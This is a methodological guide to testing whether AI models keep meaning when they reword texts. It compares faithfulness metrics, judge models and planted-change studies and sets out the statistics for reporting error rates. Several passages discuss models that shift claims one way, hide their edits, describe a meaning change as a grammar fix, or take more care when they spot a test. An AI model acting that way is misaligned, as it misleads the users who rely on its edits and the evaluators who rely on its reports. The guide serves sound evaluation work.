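| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.39 |

Paraphrasing cut AlignScore's average from 0.52 to 0.38, while inserting an irrelevant sentence from the source raised it to 0.58. The score also depended on how much source text the program compared with each summary sentence. The original legal summaries averaged 0.36 when it used single source sentences and 0.64 when it also included two neighbouring sentences on each side, so a pass mark chosen under one setting would not be valid under the other.

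MiniCheck and UniEval scores were stable except on the "negated" summaries, in which GPT-4o was supposed to restate facts using logically equivalent negatives. Mujahid and colleagues treat these drops as a weakness of the metrics, but some were probably correct responses to a change in meaning. In their printed example, the original states that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluids, and the edited version states that they do not. An entailment model also classified 54% to 68% of the negated sentences as contradicting the original summary. The researchers point out that checking sentence by sentence can exaggerate the number of contradictions, and no person checked the edits. The drops in other metrics after paraphrasing are better evidence of instability, because the same entailment model classified under 3% of paraphrased sentences as contradictions.

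In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad (2024) found that some metrics' scores changed more after harmless edits than after corrections of real errors. Adding sentences with no content could also raise the scores from most metrics.

### Comparing questions and answers

*Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) describes how the usual question-and-answer check works. A program selects phrases from the rewording, writes a question that each phrase answers, and has a model answer the questions from the source. It then compares the two sets of answers.

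For the changed version, the program might select "severe drowsiness" and generate the question "What does taking this medicine with alcohol cause in older patients?" The source gives the same answer, so the changed version passes. The question "Does this always happen?" would expose the problem, but a program that builds questions from names and noun phrases is unlikely to generate it. The method is better suited to checking doses, dates and names. When the questions come from the rewording, the method also misses anything the rewording leaves out.

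Researchers disagree about whether question-based checks are better than entailment checks. *QAFactEval* (2021) reported that a well-tuned question-based check beat entailment checks at assessing summaries, and that combining the two worked best. *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (2022) recommended entailment because question-based checks were poor at showing where an error was. Longer questions made the checks more accurate, but a question that contains nearly the whole sentence is in effect a weak entailment test. The second paper's argument is stronger for lost hedges, because someone has to find the altered wording to restore the hedge.

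### Judge models

A judge model receives both texts and a question such as "Does the second keep the meaning of the first?" It can check for any kind of change without a list of phrases or prepared questions. This table shows how each method would probably treat the changed version of the leaflet. Only the word-overlap score is an exact calculation.

| Check | "May cause" becomes "causes" | Changes it tends to miss |
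|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | High score (0.77) | Any change of one or two words |
| Embedding similarity | High score | Negation, certainty, swapped roles |
| BERTScore | High score | The same |
| Source entails rewording? | Fails, correctly | Omissions and weakened claims |
| Rewording entails source? | Passes | Additions and strengthened claims |
| Questions and answers | Usually passes | Certainty, and omissions if the questions come from the rewording |
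| Judge model | Often fails when nothing else has changed | Small changes of strength within a larger rewrite |

To reject the changed version reliably, a judge has to reason correctly about words like "may". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on inferences with "might", "must", "probably" and similar words, and only 9 beat a random baseline. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the certainty of medical findings, its F1 score, which takes account of both misses and false alarms, was 95 out of 100 for definite negatives but 67 for "possible". A judge may therefore detect a reversed diagnosis easily but confuse "possible" with "probable".

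A judge model's instructions also affect its scores. Baral's judge, a DeepSeek model, scored identical pairs 10 out of 10 and unrelated pairs about 1, but it still gave the edited legal sentences an average of 6.69. It was instructed to deduct one point per error, so a sentence with one disastrous error kept most of its points. A plainer instruction without the list of error types raised the margin from 42% to 69%.

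The judge was also more lenient when "may" became "must" (8.02) than when "must" became "may" (4.72). Baral suggests that the judge was scoring how serious a change was instead of whether the meaning had changed. But turning a permission into a duty can be very serious for the person who has to comply.

### One planted change, judged three ways

Most tests of judges use short pairs of texts that differ in little besides the change being tested. In November 2026, Kaliutau tested whether judges still reject a change when the text around it has also changed. The study used 80 English passages, each with one planted change. The change affected a modal verb such as "may" in 40 passages, a frequency or quantity word such as "often" or "some" in 29, and the precision of a figure in 11.

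Four models judged every passage under three conditions:

1. **Alone:** the passage contained the planted change and was otherwise identical to the source.
2. **Wider rewrite:** Gemma 4 31B reworded every other sentence, but had to copy the altered sentence exactly.
3. **Wider rewrite with checklist:** the judges saw the same rewrites, with an added instruction to check facts, qualifications, negation, possibility, frequency, scope and cause.

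Each time, the judge also received a copy of the source with only the heading changed, which it should accept, and a flat denial of the source, which it should reject. The table shows how many altered passages each judge wrongly approved, out of those on which it gave a usable verdict. The last two columns are in percentage points and cover only passages with usable verdicts in both conditions.

| Judge | Alone | Wider rewrite | With checklist | Rise in wider rewrite | Fall with checklist |
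|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 | 35.1 | 54.5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 | 60.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 | 34.2 | 34.2 |

Qwen was almost perfect on isolated changes, but it approved more than a third of the altered passages when the rest of the text had also changed. A team that tested only isolated changes would have missed this. No judge approved a passage when it was the only change and then rejected it in the wider rewrite.

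In one passage, "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" became "We always mistake familiarity for understanding." DeepSeek rejected this change when it was tested alone but approved the wider rewrite that included it, even though its explanation mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". With the checklist, DeepSeek rejected the same wider rewrite and cited the change in frequency.

A judge can identify a change and still treat it as unimportant. Kaliutau searched the explanations for all 166 false approvals in the wider rewrites and found both the original word and its replacement in 26 of them. None of Gemma's 61 explanations contained both words. These counts are only a rough guide to how often judges noticed a change, because an explanation can contain both words without comparing them, and a judge may detect a change without mentioning it.

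The checklist probably helped partly by setting a stricter standard, since judges had to reject any passage with changed certainty or an added or missing claim, even if the gist was the same. The study can't separate the effect of this rule from that of the list itself. But Baral's result suggests that the rule matters. In that study, a list of error types with a small penalty for each error made the judge more lenient.

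There are several reasons for caution:

- One annotator chose all the planted changes, so nobody knows how often a second would have disputed them.
- The judges were small open models, and one model wrote all the rewrites. Larger judges might do better.
- Only three of the eight comparisons met the study's own standards for complete data and correct answers on the control passages. The missing verdicts could not have reversed any result, however.
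- A review of 24 rewrites found a possible further change of meaning in 20. Some rejections under the checklist may therefore have been for these changes and not for the planted one. In the "always" example, DeepSeek cited a second change as well.

The study also never tested the checklist on faithful rewordings. Every reworded passage contained a planted change, so a judge that rejected all of them would have scored perfectly. The only acceptable passages were those with a different heading, and GLM rejected 8 of 77 of these with the checklist and 4 of 78 without it. Before adopting the checklist, a team should measure how many faithful rewordings it rejects.

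### Validating a judge of certainty

*From 'May' to 'Is'* used GPT-5.4 mini to measure how often certainty shifted, so the researchers first tested the model on planted changes. Scoring one text at a time worked badly. An older classifier gave a finding worded with "suggested" a certainty of 0.997 and the same finding worded with "strongly support" 0.999, so its scores barely distinguished the two.

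Comparing the texts side by side, in both orders, worked much better. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned step by step about each pair, it correctly identified 99 of 100 weakened sentences and 91 of 100 strengthened ones. But of 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, it rated only 62 as ties. It reported a shift in 13, and its answers for the two orders conflicted in the other 25. False alarms like those 13 inflate a measured rate of distortion, so anyone using such a judge has to correct for them.

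Reversing the order showed that some verdicts depended on which text came first. For scientific paraphrases and news rewrites in the main study, the judge's two answers conflicted in 7% to 18% of pairs, depending on the task and the model that wrote the text. The researchers gave conflicting pairs to a stronger model, GPT-5.1, again in both orders. It called half of them ties, but its answers conflicted in about a third. The researchers concluded that these pairs were ambiguous.

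They then compared the judge with people. They recruited 138 American adults with university degrees and kept 129 after quality checks. Each compared 20 of 240 pairs, so every pair received about 11 ratings. Agreement among the raters was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25.

The researchers measured how well each annotator's answers matched the average of the others', using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average annotator scored 0.34 and the judge scored 0.47, so by this measure the judge predicted the group's opinion better than a typical member did.

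A consistent model can come closer to the average rating than most people do without being a better judge of certainty, because averaging removes much of the random variation in individual answers. Baral makes the same point about legal ratings. One law student's ratings had a correlation of 0.60 with the average of the others, but Baral calculates that the average was reliable enough for an ideal measure to reach about 0.90. A similar limit for the certainty ratings would show how far a score of 0.47 could be improved.

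The pairs that people rated also came only from scientific findings. The X-ray results depend on the same judge, but nobody has compared its judgments of radiology sentences with those of radiologists, who might read "cannot exclude" differently than a layperson would.

### What to validate against when people disagree

An average rating is a reasonable benchmark if people disagree mainly through carelessness or chance, but it works less well if they apply different standards. In the legal data that Baral reanalysed, five law students rated how well 297 simplified insurance clauses kept their legal meaning, on a scale from 1 to 10. Three of them averaged about 7.6 and the other two about 4.3. The overall average was about 6.3, so a judge that always answered 6 would look moderately accurate even though it represented neither group's view.

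An automatic measure can also agree with people's ratings for the wrong reason. The difference in length between a clause and its simplification correlated at 0.64 with the students' average rating, higher than any embedding, BERTScore or entailment measure. The students deducted points for each error, and most errors were omissions, which shorten a text. But the length measure had a margin of just 1% on the edited statutes, because swapping "must" and "may" hardly changes the length.

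Planted changes avoid this problem because the correct answer comes from the edit, not from a vote. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) gives instructions for making scientific sentences claim more than their evidence supports while keeping the facts and approximate length the same, so a judge can't succeed by measuring length. But people also find the clearest planted changes easiest to label. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, three of the researchers labelled 150 of their own test pairs. Their agreement (kappa) was about 0.74 for strengthened and weakened sentences but only 0.22 for pairs meant to be equally certain. A judge could do well on obvious changes and still be unreliable on the borderline ones that are common in real rewordings.

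For borderline cases, Kaliutau suggests looking for a situation that the source allows and the rewording rules out. An older patient who drinks while taking the medicine and stays alert fits "may cause severe drowsiness" but not "causes severe drowsiness". A team could require its judge to describe such a situation before rejecting a text, and a person could then check that it fits the source but not the rewording. This won't settle every case, since Wu and colleagues' annotators followed a similar rule and still disagreed widely.

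When annotators still disagree, a team can report how well the judge matches each group instead of only the average. The team then has to decide which group to follow, which depends on who would be harmed by a mistake. For an insurance clause, the two stricter students may be the better standard, because a policyholder who relies on a wrongly approved simplification could lose a claim, while after a false rejection the insurer only has to review the simplification again.

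## Running an evaluation of a model's rewording

A good evaluation can distinguish accidental omissions from those that favor one party. A model that simplifies an insurance clause may drop a condition because the sentence was long and the condition came last. A better model would probably make that mistake less often. But better writing would not fix a model that drops conditions mainly when they protect the policyholder and then reports to the insurer that it changed only the wording.

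### When a meaning change concerns alignment

Alignment researchers study whether AI systems do what the people who use and oversee them intend. The term "alignment problem" is more useful for meaning changes with at least one of the features in this table, which ordinary mistakes would mostly lack. If it covered every change the user didn't want, such as a wrong dose in a simplified letter, it would also cover every software bug.

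| Feature | What ordinary mistakes would look like | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The change goes against what the user asked, though the model could have complied | The model also fails when someone asks about the point directly | Strict instructions; a grammar-only request |
| Changes lean one way | About as many claims get weaker as stronger | Count each direction |
| Changes depend on what the text says | Both sides of an argument suffer equally | Reverse the text's stance |
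| The model does not disclose the change | The model lists it when asked | Ask for a list of changes |

None of these features proves that a model has a motive. A tendency to strengthen claims could come from its training text. But errors that mostly go in one direction do more damage than the same number of random errors, because they add up for someone who reads many summaries instead of partly cancelling out. Distortions can also pass from one text to the next. Kaliutau cites a study of health news in which 81% of stories overstated a causal claim when the university's press release had done so, compared with 18% when it had not.

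Evaluators can often test whether the model could have complied. In Du and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash could usually identify a hedge but often lost it when rewriting. Gemini mostly needed to treat the hedge as more important, whereas a model that can't tell "possible" from "probable" needs to become more capable.

### Developers' written standards

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI released the current version of its Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. The company calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation.

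The Spec limits how far a model may improve a text in ways the user never requested. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns equally against models that follow instructions only literally and a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might later regret. The model can raise that possibility, but it should not treat its guess about a later decision as a decision the sender has already made. So a model that polishes the email may ask whether the sender wants a calmer tone, but it may not soften the tone without saying so.

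The Spec's value of honesty and transparency covers what a model does as well as what it knows, so a model that changes a conclusion and then describes its work as a grammar check would violate it. OpenAI also expanded its guidance on controlling and communicating side effects, and an unrequested change of meaning is arguably a side effect of editing. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI moved this guidance from the level that only the company controls to one that users can explicitly override.

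An earlier version, from October 2025, deals with edits more directly. In it, OpenAI (2025) tells models that translate, annotate or reformat a text to leave alone everything they weren't asked to change. Its example is a request to add type labels to code that probably contains a bug. The model should keep the bug and, in a chat, mention it below the code. If a developer wants only the code, the model should add no comment. The chat approach would suit a discharge letter with a doubtful dose. Leaving out the comment would be dangerous if a hospital sent the output straight to patients, so the hospital would need to give the model somewhere else to report its doubts.

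Under the October 2025 version, deliberately withholding important information also counts as a lie, and models should be forthright about "anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential". Mowshowitz found that the 2026 update changed little in philosophy or practice, but an evaluator should still quote the version in force on the day of the test, because a particular rule may have been dropped.

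Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. An evaluator can easily pass or fail a rewording against a rule such as "change only what the user asked for". With a standard based on character, the evaluator has to decide what an honest and careful editor would have done, and should write that down before testing. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) says that it doesn't fully fit some models built for specialised uses, so a team testing one of those should check which standard applies.

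Developers describe these documents as aims, and OpenAI accepts that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) reports significant gaps between such documents and models' behaviour, citing an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. In OpenAI's tests before the current version of the Spec, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. That score covers everything from dangerous requests to the quality of the work, so it is weak evidence of how often a model alters a letter it is asked to reword. An evaluator can also judge a rewording against the user's request alone, whatever the developer has published.

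### Choosing tasks and marking claims

The tasks should be ones that people give to models in practice. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* based its test prompts on how participants had used a model for an essay. The prompts asked for a general revision, minimal edits, a grammar check, the completion of an unfinished essay, or an expansion of existing ideas. A hospital could base its prompts on the requests its staff type.

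The source texts need to contain details that rewording could lose, such as conditions, doses or hedges, because a text without them will come through almost any rewording unharmed. But a collection chosen for its many hedges will exaggerate how often rewording changes the meaning of ordinary letters. The simplest solution is to use a random sample to estimate the everyday rate and a difficult set to test how the model handles texts with a lot to preserve, and to keep the two sets of results separate.

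Who wrote the source texts also matters. Kaliutau used passages from a competition called *Name That LLM*, labeled as the output of 17 different models. AI-written prose may already have the style that a model would give a person's writing, so a rewrite may change it less. The essays in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* date from 2021, before ChatGPT, so they are a better guide to how rewording affects human writing.

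Before anyone reads an output, someone who understands the subject marks the claims in the original text that the rewording must keep, along with their qualifiers, and grades how much harm losing each could do. For a personal message, the author should do this.

A team with a fixed budget learns more from 300 texts reworded once than from 30 texts reworded ten times, because a model that misreads an awkward sentence may repeat the same error in all ten versions.

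### Collecting the rewordings and coding them blind

The evaluator gives the model each source twice, in separate conversations, once with a plain instruction and once with a strict one. The plain instruction should read like one a busy person would type, such as "can you make this easier to read". The strict one adds that the model must keep every number, condition and expression of doubt. If the errors disappear under the strict instruction, the hospital can fix its prompt. If they remain, it needs a different model or a human check.

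The team should use the settings that users get by default, record the model's exact version and the date, and save everything the model writes, including any comments around the text. It should also include refusals and incomplete outputs in the results. Kaliutau had 36 missing verdicts out of 960 and recalculated every result with the missing ones set to whichever values would weaken the conclusion most, which takes a few minutes and prevents later arguments about the missing data.

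Two coders then work separately through each pair of texts, using the steps for coding form, effect and permission. They should not know which model or instruction produced a rewording. If people have reworded some of the same sources, their versions are mixed in with the models' versions.

To code an omission, a coder has to know which text is the original, but that knowledge could influence a judgement about which text sounds more certain. *From 'May' to 'Is'* avoids this with a blind comparison that has five possible answers, from one text clearly sounding more certain to the other clearly doing so. Coders can make that comparison first and then learn which text is the original. The team calculates the coders' agreement before any discussion, then settles the differences.

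### Measuring the judge

Two people can code a few hundred letters but not a hundred thousand, so most teams will also want a judge model. Before trusting it, they need to know its sensitivity, the share of texts with changed meaning that it flags, and its specificity, the share of faithful texts that it accepts.

Planted changes measure sensitivity. They should be placed in full rewrites, because Kaliutau's judges approved many more of them there than in otherwise untouched passages. Good paraphrases measure specificity and need as much care as the planted changes, because a copy of the source with a new heading is too easy to accept. Kaliutau recommends controls that match the valid rewrites a system is supposed to accept. Here, those are complete rewordings that two people have compared with the source and found faithful.

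A team that adjusts the judge's instructions should do so on one set of texts and make its final measurements on another. Kaliutau chose the checklist in an earlier study of 40 topics, froze it, and then tested it on 80 new ones. Kaliutau also set the pass marks beforehand: usable verdicts on at least 95% of pairs, acceptance of at least 90% of the harmless controls, and acceptance of no more than 5% of the flat denials.

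### From flags to a rate

The share of texts that a judge flags is not the share that changed, because the judge misses some changes and raises some false alarms. A standard formula corrects for both:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of a model's polished emails, the rate corrected for the judge's errors is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.70 = 10%.

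The correction only lowers the rate from 12% to 10%, but the judge made many individual errors. Of the 1,000 emails, 100 had changed in meaning, and the judge flagged 75 of those and missed 25. It also flagged 45 of the 900 faithful emails, so more than a third of its 120 flags were wrong. The rate is usable, but a single flag is not proof that an email's meaning changed.

The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the team estimated specificity from 100 good paraphrases, of which the judge wrongly flagged 5, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from under 2% to over 11%. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from about 1% to 14%, even if every other figure were exact. With 1,000 paraphrases and 50 false alarms, that range narrows to 8% to 12%. The sensitivity matters less here, since estimating it from 100 planted changes would leave the corrected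 rate between about 9% and 12%. When changes are rare, a team should spend more of its effort on good paraphrases than on planted changes, which is the opposite of what Kaliutau's study did.

The formula also assumes that the judge catches real changes as often as planted ones. If it catches only half of the real ones, the true rate is 0.07 / 0.45, or nearly 16%. Coders can check this by reading all 120 flagged emails and a random 200 of the 880 that passed. If they confirm 75 of the flags and find 6 changes among the 200, the estimate is 75 + (6 / 200) × 880 ≈ 101 changed emails, or 10%. This takes longer but doesn't depend on planted changes.

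### The same text with its stance reversed

A team can test whether a model treats some opinions differently by writing pairs of short essays that argue opposite sides of a question, such as whether to close a high street to cars. Both essays need the same structure, length and number of hedges, and two readers should confirm that they are equally well argued. The team then gives the model the same request for each essay, and coders record whether the model weakened the conclusion.

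Only pairs in which the model weakened exactly one of the two conclusions are evidence about whether it favors a side. Suppose that, of 100 pairs, the model weakened only the essay against the closure in 20 and only the essay for it in 5. If the side made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4 times in 1,000.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* offers some suggestive evidence, as models' edits often made students' essays more neutral or more favourable towards self-driving cars. One student had listed objections, including a learning curve and lost profits in other industries, before concluding that the benefits were greater. GPT-5 mini's general revision left out those two objections and called continued investment and deployment "the responsible course". But the students had chosen their own sides and written different essays, so something other than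 the side they took may explain the pattern. *From 'May' to 'Is'* also provides evidence against a simple preference, since the models' stated opinions had almost no relation to which scientific claims they strengthened.

Even a clear difference would have more than one explanation. The model may have learned from far more text on one side and may drift towards that side's familiar phrases. Running the test on invented subjects, such as two imaginary brands of paint, would show how much of the difference comes from the essays' wording.

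### A grammar-only request

When someone asks only for grammar corrections, the model must not change the meaning, so coders have much less to disagree about. The team puts a known number of grammatical errors into each text and uses ordinary software to list every difference between that text and the model's output. Coders then sort the differences into corrections, unrequested edits that keep the meaning, and changes of meaning.

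An evaluation needs to count the errors a model corrects, the other edits it makes, and how many of those other edits change the meaning. For example, a model given 50 texts with 10 errors each might correct 490 of the 500 errors, which looks excellent, but also make 200 other edits, 12 of which change the meaning. If those 12 are in different texts, the model has changed the meaning of nearly a quarter of the texts. The evaluation should also include some texts without errors, where any edit is unnecessary.

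The clearest published failure is still the student essay in which Claude Haiku reversed a comparison while editing the grammar, but the essay came with an expert's comments, which make the result harder to interpret. A cleaner test would give the model only the text and the request.

### Asking the model what it changed

Right after the model rewords a text, the team asks it to list every change that could affect the meaning, quoting the old and new words. The quotations matter because a model can mention a change but dismiss it, as one of Kaliutau's judges did. The coders' own record is the answer key.

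If a model's list of its changes omits one, the model may have failed to detect the change, or it may have detected it and left it out. To separate these cases, the team can give both texts to the same model in a new conversation and ask for the differences. Suppose coders found 40 meaning changes and the model listed 22. If the model finds 12 of the other 18 in the new conversation, then it could detect but did not disclose 30% of all the changes.

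Such a gap would still not show concealment. Unlike a request to edit, a request to compare two texts directs a model to their differences, and a model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next. Repeating the test several times would show whether the gap is stable. The results would be more worrying if the lists mostly left out changes in one direction, or if the output included a claim that the model had changed nothing of substance.

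The test should take place in a chat, where users can expect the model to explain its changes. It would be unfair to fail a model for not explaining them if a developer had told it to return only the text. Evaluators should also record what the model discloses before anyone asks, since few users will ask.

### Making the test resemble real use

Current models often identify a prompt as a possible test, and they may take more care when they do. A rate measured with obvious test prompts could therefore be lower than the rate that patients and students experience. OpenAI evidently expects its models to notice tests. In a passage of the current Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tells them to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task shows signs of being part of an evaluation.

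A model can detect a test from a single sentence with a carefully placed "may", a blank where a name should be, or the same tidy instruction repeated three hundred times. Real requests have typing errors, irrelevant attachments and earlier messages. If privacy rules prevent a hospital from using real letters, staff can replace the names and dates in them with plausible ones instead of blanks.

A team can also measure the effect by sending the same sources to the model twice, once in a realistic conversation and once with a prompt that looks like an exam, and comparing how often the meaning changes. If the exam prompt produces fewer changes, the rate from the realistic conversation is the one to report. Strict instructions need similar caution because a long list of warnings about faithfulness looks like part of an evaluation. Some of the improvement may come from that resemblance and not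 from the instructions themselves.

Some developers let outsiders read a model's reasoning, and evaluators should search it for mentions of tests. Finding none is weak evidence that the model did not respond to signs of being tested, because it may respond to them without mentioning them in its reasoning.

### Reporting the results

A useful report has a row for each combination of form, effect, severity and visibility that coders found. In the invented example below, a model simplified 300 hospital letters under both instructions, and professional editors simplified the same letters. No letter contains more than one change.

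| Form | Effect | Severity | The patient would need | Plain | Strict | Editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Certainty, stronger | Moderate | The original letter | 60 | 24 | 14 |
| Addition | Certainty, weaker | Mild | The original letter | 30 | 22 | 12 |
| Omission | Scope | High | The original letter | 14 | 5 | 4 |
| Substitution | Quantity | High | A pharmacist | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Omission | Negation | Potentially life-threatening | A pharmacist | 0 | 0 | 0 |

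These results show the hospital that the strict instruction prevents most losses of conditions, and that the model handles quantities about as well as the editors do. The hospital could not have learned either from a single total of 107 changed letters out of 300.

Despite the zeros in the last row, the model could drop a "not" in up to about 1% of letters. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no case in 300 independent letters would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.01. For a hospital that sends 50,000 letters a year, 1% would be 500 letters. A quick approximation for this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of texts, so ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 letters with no cases found. The limit assumes that the check catches every case. If a judge catches three quarters of them, the limit rises to about 1.3%.

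Under the plain instruction, 60 of the 90 certainty shifts made a claim stronger and 30 made one weaker. If each shift were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.002, so the tendency to strengthen claims is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 12 shifts, the same two-to-one ratio (8 against 4) could easily be due to chance, because a split at least that uneven would have a probability of about 0.39.

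However, equal odds of a shift toward more or less confidence may not be a fair comparison, because hospital letters contain many hedges and a hedge is easier to lose than to gain. Reporting the shifts separately for hedged and confident claims shows whether they still lean in one direction after accounting for this.

Counting strengthened and weakened claims separately can also show differences between models that the total hides. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, GPT-5.4 nano changed the certainty of 44% of the 397 scientific findings it rewrote as news, and the full GPT-5.4 changed 46%. Based on the published percentages, the smaller model strengthened about 92 findings and weakened about 84, a difference that could easily be chance. The larger model strengthened about 60 and weakened about 123, a split with a probability below 1 in 100,000 if both directions were equally likely.

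### Common faults

Many evaluations report only one overall score. As with those two models, equal scores can hide different behaviour, and a reader can't learn about lethal errors from an average that mostly reflects stiff sentences.

Easy sources produce low rates for every model. If only 10 of 100 leaflets contain a condition and the model drops 5 of those conditions, the rate is 5% of leaflets but 50% of conditions. A report should give both figures, because a hospital planning its workload needs the rate per leaflet, and a patient whose leaflet contains a condition needs the rate per condition.

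Without a human baseline, nobody can tell whether 60 strengthened claims is a high number. An editor who receives the same text and instruction as the model is a better baseline than the text's own author. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, students revised their own essays. They were free to change their position on self-driving cars, which a model asked to edit someone else's essay should not do, so their revisions set a lenient standard for preserving meaning.

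Finally, a judge may miss the same errors that a model from its own family makes. *From 'May' to 'Is'* used GPT-5.4 mini as its judge and also tested it as a writer. It had the fewest shifts on both tasks among the eight models in the study's comparison of sizes. It may be good at preserving the level of certainty, but a model that overlooks a lost hedge when judging might well lose the same hedge when writing. The stronger model that reviewed the conflicting verdicts also came from OpenAI.

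Kaliutau's figures are more reassuring about whether a model favors its own rewrites when judging them. Gemma wrote all the rewrites and approved more of the altered ones than any other judge, but it was also the most lenient with isolated changes in passages it had not rewritten. When the surrounding text changed, its false approvals rose about as much as Qwen's. Adding a second judge from another developer, and having human coders check an equal sample from each model, would show whether the ranking depends on the judge.
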